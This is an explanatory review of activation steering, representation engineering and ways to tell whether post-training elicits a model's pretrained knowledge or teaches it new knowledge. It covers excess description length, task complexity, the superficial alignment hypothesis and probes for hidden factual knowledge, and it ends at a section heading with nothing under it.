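# Can editing a language model's activations bring out knowledge from pretraining without adding new knowledge?

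## What does it mean to edit a model's internal representations?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. People can change how the model behaves by rewriting the prompt or training the network further. Since about 2020, researchers have developed another option, which is to alter the numbers the model computes partway through a run without changing the trained network. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on this approach, which it calls representation engineering. Others call it activation engineering or activation steering. A common view is that these edits can bring out what a model learned in training but cannot teach it anything. To judge that view, we need to know what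 an edit changes and where the numbers in the edit come from.

### Weights and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each vector has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in some of the early steering work.

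The running vector at each token is the residual stream. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, it starts as an encoding of the token and its position. From then on each component of the network reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Some of these components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "The capital of Australia is", a head working at "is" can pick up material from the position of "Australia". The others are multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which work on one token's vector at a time:

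h ← h + MLP(h)

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the attention heads to routers and describes the MLPs as processing what the heads have gathered. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last token into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute vectors called activations, or internal representations. Training fixes the weights, so they are the same for every prompt, while the activations differ. An activation edit is any change to the activations during a run that leaves the weights fixed.

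Pretraining produces a base model by repeatedly adjusting the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. To train fewer parameters, they often freeze the original weights and train pairs of thin matrices alongside them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Nobody writes facts into the network by hand at any stage. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether a given fact is in the weights.

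A fact can also reach an answer through the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which the prompt contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. For example, the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers Warsaw is drawing on its weights, while one that answers London is drawing on activations produced by the prompt. The experiment covered 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital, and the models gave one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. So activations can hold information that the weights lack, as they do whenever a user pastes in that morning's news. Whether editing the activations can also add such information is in dispute.

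### Steering, step by step

Steering, the simplest activation edit, adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen strength. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called Activation Addition that needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to make the vector. The experimenter pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the first prompt's activations minus the second's. The experimenter then adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer while the model runs on a user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", but with the love vector added it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you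 forever".

Any two prompts differ in many respects besides the intended one. Later methods therefore average over many examples to get a more stable direction, a development that *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces. The usual recipe now runs as follows:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in one property, for instance honest and dishonest answers to the same questions.
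2. Run the model on all of them and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token.
3. Average each set and subtract: v = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set).
4. On a new input, replace h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. If the honest prompts average (2, 1) and the dishonest ones average (0, 1), then their difference, v, is (2, 0). The second entry is 0 because that number has the same average for both sets of prompts. With α at 1.5, adding αv changes an activation of (−1, 4) to (2, 4), which the remaining layers then process as usual.

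One of many variants, in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026), scales v to length one and multiplies it by the length of h, so that a given α produces the same relative change at every token. Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial and error. Turner and colleagues built a vector for the topic of weddings and tried it at each layer of GPT-2 XL. It had some effect even at the first layer and worked best at the sixth, where steering to the topic succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without the edit.

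It is a little surprising that plain addition works at all. The standard explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, so moving along that direction gives more of the concept. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much better support for the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong form, that all are. So when a steering vector fails, the model may lack the concept, or it may encode it in a form that a difference of averages cannot capture.

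Stronger edits can also damage a model's other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the edits that change behaviour most while keeping this damage within a fixed limit. Control experiments indicated that the effects depend on the learned directions rather than on generic disturbance of the activations. But edits that stayed within the limit on the protected benchmarks could still harm abilities those benchmarks did not cover.

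### Where the vector comes from

Nothing in the formula h + αv restricts what v may be. In the recipe above, v comes from the model's own runs. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, call such directions harvested, and contrast them with directions that an experimenter manufactures from a list of correct answers. Wehner and colleagues draw a similar line between "input reading" and "output optimization". In the latter, the experimenter defines a score for the outputs and adjusts v, usually by gradient descent, until the frozen model produces outputs that score well:

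v* = the v that minimises loss(model's output when h becomes h + v)

Editing internal representations includes trained edits such as LoReFT, which learns low-rank changes to the activations. The procedure is very close to fine-tuning. It needs outside data and a training loop, and the only real difference is that training updates the edit instead of the model's weights.

Editing activations can be equivalent to editing weights. The last step of an MLP layer computes Wx + b, where b is the bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. Adding a scaled steering vector αv to the layer's output at every token gives Wx + (b + αv), which is the same layer with a different bias. Wehner and colleagues point out this equivalence, and Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". Since a bias is one of the model's weights, we can't conclude that an edit is unable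 to add knowledge just because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The two kinds of change do differ in size. For Qwen2.5-7B, Tan and colleagues compare a single vector of 3,584 numbers with a LoRA adapter of 10,092,544. At 16 bits per number, the vector can hold at most about 57,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, which is roughly three pages of plain text. A frozen network may be able to use only a small part of that capacity, but the vector still has ample room for a name or a date.

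A harvested vector can also contain outside information. If one set of prompts states that a certain candidate won an election and the other set does not, the difference between the average activations may carry some of that statement, since the model has just read it. For any edit, we therefore have to ask what its maker knew and whether that knowledge went into v.

### The claim under test

The idea that edits elicit knowledge rather than add it draws heavily on Turner and colleagues, though their paper makes the claim more carefully. They start from the observation that models score higher on many benchmarks when asked to think step by step or shown a few solved examples. They argue that such prompts supply no "extra task-relevant information" and do not change the algorithm the network runs, so the ability must already have been present. From this they infer an "elicitation overhang",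 meaning that models have abilities and information that nobody yet knows how to bring out. They propose activation edits as a better way to do so.

The remark about extra information concerns prompts, and the paper reports no such finding for activation edits. Even for prompts the remark is slightly overstated, since solved examples show the format and the kind of answer wanted. Turner and colleagues offer only an opinion about edits, which they compare with fine-tuning: they "doubt that activation engineering can e.g. teach a model a new skill". In the revised paper, *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) kept both the overhang and the doubt but withdrew the earlier claim to the best results in the field. On one standard set of prompts, their edit lowered a toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while a rival method reached 0.090.

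Their experiments could not have settled the doubt. Affection and weddings are ordinary subjects in GPT-2 XL's training text, so steering the model towards them shows only that an edit can select among things it could already write about. They also tested the wedding vector on 29,774 factual sentences and found that it barely changed the answers. This is good evidence that the edit does little harm to unrelated knowledge, but it doesn't show whether some other edit could add a fact.

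Wehner and colleagues argue more firmly that representation engineering cannot control a concept the network never learned, because it relies on representations the model already has. This argument is persuasive for vectors that come from the model's own runs. It is less obviously right for the optimised edits that their survey also covers, because the training data can shape v directly. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a parallel claim about fine-tuning, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and later training mostly brings it out.

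"Bringing out" can also cover combining abilities that a model learned separately. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Possibly no prompt would get it to write eloquent mathematics, because nothing in its training data was both eloquent and mathematical. An edit might activate the machinery for both at once. The resulting prose would be unlike anything in the training data, but they would still count it as elicitation because the model already had both abilities.

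### Sydney, Canberra and a late election

A model might give Sydney as the capital of Australia even though its weights store Canberra. Current models rarely make this mistake; *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes an answer in which even the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 correctly names Canberra. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records an odder failure, in which a seven-billion-parameter model had to name the city of the Sydney Opera House and, after some reasoning, answered Petersham.

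Language models can favour a big city over the correct capital. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 models on capitals. In 42 of the items, the wrong answer was the most populous city, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for Illinois. They also applied each model's final readout step to its middle layers to see which city each layer favoured. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, leaned towards the big city in its middle layers and towards the capital by the end. Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout. GPT-2, the smallest, favoured the big city throughout, which could mean either that it stores the capitals but fails to use them or that it never learned them.

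Suppose a model is asked to name the winner of an election held after its training data ended. Its weights may hold information about the candidates, the polls and the history of the parties, so it can guess, but they don't contain the result. An experimenter who knows the result can still get the right answer by adding a vector that makes the model name the winner. If there are two candidates, choosing which candidate's vector to add supplies the one bit of information the model lacked.

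Similarly, when a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a vector that pushes it towards the word "Canberra" produces the right answer whether or not the weights store it. A fair test needs an edit made without using the answer, such as a direction computed from true and false statements about other subjects. If that edit changes the model's answer from Sydney to Canberra, the city's name came from the weights. On the election question, the same edit can draw only on the model's guess.

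## How can eliciting knowledge be told apart from teaching it?

The Canberra test depends on making the edit without using the answer. Fine-tuning seldom meets this condition, because the training examples usually include answers to the same kind of question. Edits optimised by a training loop have the same problem. In these cases we need another way to tell elicitation, which makes a model show knowledge or skill already in its weights, from teaching, which adds knowledge or skill that was not there.

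A rise in a model's score is little evidence of whether training elicited a skill or taught it. Imagine two models that both score zero on a multiplication test. One can multiply but replies to every question with a remark about arithmetic, while the other never learned to multiply. Fine-tuning takes both to 90%. It elicited the skill in the first model and taught it to the second, but their scores are the same before and after. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent dangerous ability, whereas teaching it takes much more information.

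Fine-tuning can raise a model's score even on questions whose answers aren't in the fine-tuning data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the training data for Meta's Llama-3 8B ended. The base model got 8% of the direct questions right. After they fine-tuned it to reason through multi-step questions, on data that didn't mention those events, its accuracy rose to 32%. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model about the events, so the model must have become better at guessing or at using related things it knew.

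Three recent proposals for distinguishing eliciting knowledge from teaching it use more than a model's score. Accessible support is about how likely the right behaviour was before training. Excess description length measures how much information a model takes from its training data. Task complexity is the length of the shortest set of instructions that would get the same result.

### Accessible support

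A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so in a strict sense it could already produce anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, within a finite budget of samples or search. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely. If training adds behaviours to the set, they call it capability creation, which is close to what teaching means here.

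Developers call everything after pretraining post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base model. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of response y to prompt x is

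q*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where p0 is the base model's probability, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the right answer gets a reward of 1, every other answer gets 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the base model gave that answer a probability of 0.001, the probability rises to about 0.96. If the base model gave it a probability of 10^-12, the probability rises only to about one in 45 million, a change too small to notice.

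So a model can go from almost always wrong to almost always right even if training has only made an existing behaviour more common. The change can also look sudden. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.2), the answer that started with a probability of 0.001 reaches only 0.13.

In theory, a weaker penalty would make even the very unlikely answer likely, since at β = 0.03 the formula raises its probability from 10^-12 to above 0.99. But reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, and the model would initially produce this answer about once in a trillion attempts, so the definition has to mention a budget.

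Ordinary fine-tuning uses demonstrations, meaning examples of good responses, and has no explicit reward. Li and Liu fit it into the same formula by working out what the reward would have to be:

R(x, y) = β · log( p_demo(y|x) / p0(y|x) )

Here p_demo is the probability of the response among the demonstrations. Putting this reward into the formula gives q* = p_demo, as it should. However, the ratio grows without limit as p0 approaches zero. If the demonstrations contain responses that the base model would practically never give, training does more than change the probabilities of existing behaviours. Li and Liu therefore reject the common shorthand that fine-tuning imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. Demonstrations from a stronger model can add behaviour that the base model lacked, and reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify existing behaviour.

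Some behaviours need a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It would write the whole proof about once in 10^20 attempts. With a checker that approves each correct step before the model goes on, it needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Li and Liu consider such cases borderline but lean towards calling them creation, because the search has changed what the model can reach. Turner and colleagues, who counted their imagined eloquent mathematician as elicitation, would presumably call this proof elicitation too, since the model could already do every part. People can therefore disagree about what to call such a case even if they agree on what happened.

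To check whether a base model could already produce an answer, researchers can sample it many times. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. The result depends on the k that researchers choose, since an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples may appear in a million. Li and Liu accept this, and offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea rather than a quantity with a single correct estimator.

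A more serious problem is that a model can guess short answers. Asked who won an election with two candidates, a model that knows nothing of the result will name the winner about half the time. The right answer is therefore within its accessible support, and training on the result would count as elicitation even though it added a bit of information that the weights lacked. Accessible support works much better for long proofs or computer programs, which a model would almost never get right by luck.

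### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues instead count the bits that a model absorbs from its training data. They start from the loss, which measures how much the correct answer surprises the model:

loss = −log2 (probability the model gave to the correct answer)

The loss is 1 bit when the model gives the answer a probability of one half, and 10 bits when the probability is 1/1,024. The loss is also the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model, because an efficient code uses shorter messages for likelier answers.

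Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model. Alice sends Bob the first answer, using the model's predictions as the code, and both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. She then sends the second answer using the updated model, and so on. By the end Bob has an identical trained model, and the cost of the messages is the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trained on that example. Even the finished model would need some bits to encode fresh answers, because its predictions are imperfect. Excess description length (EDL) leaves those bits out:

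EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on test examples), summed over i = 1 to n

Suppose two training runs of 1,000 examples each reduce the loss from 1 bit to 0.1. In the first run, the loss stays at 1 for two examples and then drops to 0.1. Those two examples each add 0.9 bits to the EDL and the rest add nothing, so the EDL is 1.8 bits. In the second run, the loss falls evenly, so the average excess over the final loss is 0.45 bits and the EDL is about 450 bits. Both models end at the same loss, but the second needed about 250 times as much information to get there, so it probably had more to learn.

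Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to explain what the EDL means. If the labels are random coin flips, each takes 1 bit to encode and the final test loss is also 1 bit, so the EDL is zero however long training lasts. The model may memorise every label, but this doesn't help it predict new ones.

Another toy model, hypothesis collapse, shows how one example can be enough to elicit an ability a model already has. A language model could reasonably respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already give all these kinds of response, it can learn from one example which kind to give. With eight equally likely rules that each predict a different answer, encoding the example's answer takes log2 8 = 3 bits, and the model is then certain which rule applies.

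They overstate this for yes-or-no labels, saying that the mutual information between such a label and the rule can equal the whole uncertainty about the rule. Mutual information is an average, and here it can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is at most 1 bit. A single surprising label can give more. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" gives 3 bits, but it happens one time in eight. The argument about elicitation still holds, since a few bits are enough to choose between a few skills.

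If a task requires answers of the form "The answer is X", the loss falls quickly as the model learns the wording, then more slowly as it learns to get X right. An experimenter who scores every token could mistake the quick fall for elicitation of the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only X, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

When a model is being taught, EDL per example tends to rise and then fall as training examples are added, whereas in elicitation it falls from the start because the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. Suppose a task involves 100 separate concepts, each worth 1 bit, and each training example covers one of them at random. After 10 examples the model still lacks about 90 of the concepts, so its test loss has barely fallen and the EDL is only about 0.05 bits per example. This rises to about 0.3 at around 180 examples, when most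 of the concepts have been covered. By 1,000 examples it has dropped to 0.1, because the later examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

EDL can miss isolated facts that a model has learned. For example, a model could be trained on 1,000 invented people, each with a random three-digit code that carries about 10 bits. If the test covers other people, the loss stays at 10 bits and the EDL is near zero, although the model may have memorised 10,000 bits. If the test covers the same people, the final loss can fall to nearly zero and the EDL is about 10,000 bits. A low EDL therefore shows that the training taught nothing only if the test covers what it might have taught. Narrow skills are a milder case, because a rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of the test questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits.

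For facts of this kind, it makes more sense to measure how much the model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured this with controlled sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that language models can store about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter.

The training method also affects EDL. With a very low learning rate, a model that already has the knowledge will improve slowly and accumulate a large EDL. The run with an EDL of 450 bits might therefore have been elicitation with a low learning rate. Donoway and colleagues advise holding the method fixed when comparing runs. So far their theory covers only training on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning. In principle their formula could also apply to a steering vector that gradient descent adjusts one example at a time, with the vector replacing the weights. It could not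 apply to a harvested vector, which is computed by subtraction and so has no sequence of losses to add up.

### How small can an update be?

The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), applies EDL to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform about as well took orders of magnitude more information.

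In their most convincing experiment, Donoway and colleagues controlled what the models knew. They first taught the models a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a related task. After this training, the related task showed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information than before. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. The patterns held for Llama 3 models of one to eight billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion.

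Donoway and colleagues also found limits on how much a LoRA adapter can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per trained parameter for teaching. They do not yet have a theory that predicts these values.

Other researchers have limited the size of the update directly. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes fine-tuning that changed only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes. The random choice matters because selecting parameters to suit the task could have added further information.

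*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same result. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on worked solutions also trains the model to copy their wording, while the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

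*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) gives a rough comparison of how much networks need to adjust with and without pretraining. Bert-tiny, a small pretrained language model, learned a text classification task with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 adjustable numbers, or about half a percent of the parameters that the experiment allowed to change. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14 to 32%. These networks differed from bert-tiny in ways other than pretraining, and the paper warns against extending the result to large models.

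A 26-byte update is too small to hold the rules of arithmetic, the English language and a method for solving word problems, so almost all of that must have been in the Qwen model already. When a tiny update produces a large ability, that is therefore strong evidence of elicitation. But an update's small size is no evidence about whether someone added a single fact, because 26 bytes is enough to store a surname.

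These results also suggest that a steering vector might have enough parameters to elicit a great deal. A vector for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, which is within the range that recovered 95% of the gap. Such a vector might not do as well, though, because the NeurIPS experiments changed weights scattered through the network, while a steering vector adds the same values at one place.

### Task complexity

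Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the length of a computer program. They call the complexity of a task, given a model, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, with access to θ, is at least δ }

T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P the program. The program can use the weights free of charge, but everything else it needs counts towards its length, including prompts, training examples and new parameters. Without the weights, a program that solves maths problems written in English would have to be very long. If a short one is enough with the weights, most of what the task requires must be in them. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

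I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the best. Some contained a compressed prompt with a few solved examples, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained the weights of a LoRA adapter. Prompts gave the best results among very short programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

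Counting length in this way avoids the common mistake of overestimating how much information fine-tuning adds. If the training set is 30 million bits long, a program can contain the training set and redo the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning adds no more than about 30 million bits, even if it changes all three billion weights of a small model.

The programs were short. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The researchers also examined how task complexity changes during training, starting from randomly initialised weights. The best GSM8K score they could get from an untrained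 Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

Getting the best score from a pretrained model can take a far longer program. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, levelled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it far easier to reach.

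That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the researchers note that both models were post-trained on training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the effect. They ran two further tasks to separate the two explanations. Second, post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program they tried raised the pretrained model's score that high, even when the program was as large as the model itself. A better program may exist that they didn't find, or post-training may have taught the model something.

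The method gives only an upper limit on complexity, so it can show that a short program exists but can't rule one out. No one can yet estimate C(T_δ), the length needed without a model, so the information in the model remains unmeasured. Single facts are again a problem, because a program that prints the winner of an election is very short with or without a language model. Even 545 bytes would hold the names of about fifty capital cities. A short program is good evidence of elicitation only if the task would need a long one without the model.

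### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues devised task complexity to make sense of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. *LIMA* infers from this that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

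"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation even though its fine-tuning data contained none, and adding 30 example dialogues to that data greatly improved this ability.

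The results show how quickly a capable base model can learn to behave like an assistant. They are much weaker evidence about where its capabilities came from, because the judges chose the response they preferred, and a model can win such a comparison on tone and layout.

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The maths version got 46.5% of GSM8K right and the LIMA version 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their responses to the same problems, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. On multi-step factual questions, GPT-4o did more often choose the version with the relevant training.

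They also varied the number of examples across the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each curve. They argued from this that the models had not learned all their capabilities in pretraining, and that the hypothesis was at best an oversimplification.

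The evidence refutes the idea that a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do. But it doesn't show that the extra examples taught new skills, because more training could also make a model use an existing skill more reliably. And 1,000 problems is still a small number, so the model's reaching 46.5% with them could equally support the hypothesis.

In a 2025 Interconnects newsletter post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues that post-training mostly draws out what the base model has to offer. He compares it to the work of a Formula 1 team, which starts the season with a new chassis and engine and then gains a lot of speed from aerodynamics. He still calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because post-training changes much more than style. Reinforcement learning on some maths problems, for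 example, can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which then raise its scores on many other tests. Lambert agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He thinks it safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining.

Lambert mainly objects to the word "superficial". A change can draw entirely on what the model already has and still make it far more useful.

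Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to define "superficial" precisely. They took a Llama 2 base model and retrained only its last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, to imitate the chat version. They counted whatever the model gained as superficial. The retraining removed all the unsafe and toxic responses that their tests measured. On average it recovered 78% of the chat model's gain in truthfulness but only 58% of its gain in maths. In one example, the retrained model set out a shopping problem in neat steps, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. They conclude that alignment also involves deeper changes in reasoning and in the use of context.

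Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer these objections by restating the hypothesis as the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough to get a high score from a pretrained model. They reply to Raghavendra and Lambert that this does not require performance to level off after a few examples. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a 4,358-bit program, but getting to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and still longer ones hardly helped. A short program can therefore be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it perfectly would take a much longer one. In reply to Chen and colleagues, they show that retraining the last layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it.

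The reply to Chen is persuasive. If 13 numbers placed elsewhere in a network can bring out strong mathematical performance, the failure of a retrained last layer is weak evidence about whether the skill was there. The reply to Raghavendra is partly a concession, since it weakens Zhou and colleagues' "almost entirely" to "many tasks". It also leaves open how short a program must be and how high a score must be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff and reported the whole curve instead.

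*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still defends a stronger claim, that pretraining sets the ceiling for everything that follows and that no post-training can elicit an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. It describes how fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model level with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, and argues that the most natural explanation is that the pretrained weights already contained the ability to reason. If "elicit" has its usual meaning, the part about eliciting is true by definition. The claim about a ceiling is a real prediction, but success with 1,000 examples on one kind of task can't establish it. To test it, someone would have to train a model on something its pretraining definitely lacked, as researchers have done with unfamiliar facts.

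## Do models store facts that they do not state?

Editing activations can bring out a fact only if the weights already store it. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing, because a model that stores Canberra as Australia's capital might still answer Sydney. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much knowledge models store but do not state.

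### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues begin with a list of plausible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong. A scoring function uses information from the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that function, is the share of pairs it ranks the right way round:

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

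If K is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. An external scoring function can use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by more than chance would explain.

One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking by these probabilities put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each candidate was correct did so in five, and a score computed from its activations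 did so in all eight.

### The *Inside-Out* experiment

The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions. They asked who wrote a book, whom a person married, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. The researchers left out questions about capitals because there are only about 200 capitals to choose from.

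Each model answered every question once by always taking the most likely next token, then 1,000 more times by random sampling. In 64% of cases the dataset's answer was not among these answers, so the researchers added it. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated that it was right more than 99% of the time.

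The researchers used three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted. The internal score came from a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation. They trained it on 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just detect whether the model stored facts about the subject.

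The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's. For example, if the external score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was relatively good at checking answers when asked.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in any sample. The figure is 7.2% if we also require that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. These answers are outside the model's accessible support at a budget of 1,000 samples. Li and Liu would therefore say that training the model to produce them creates a capability, but if the probe is right, the weights already held the facts.

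Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

### Could the probe have learned the task?

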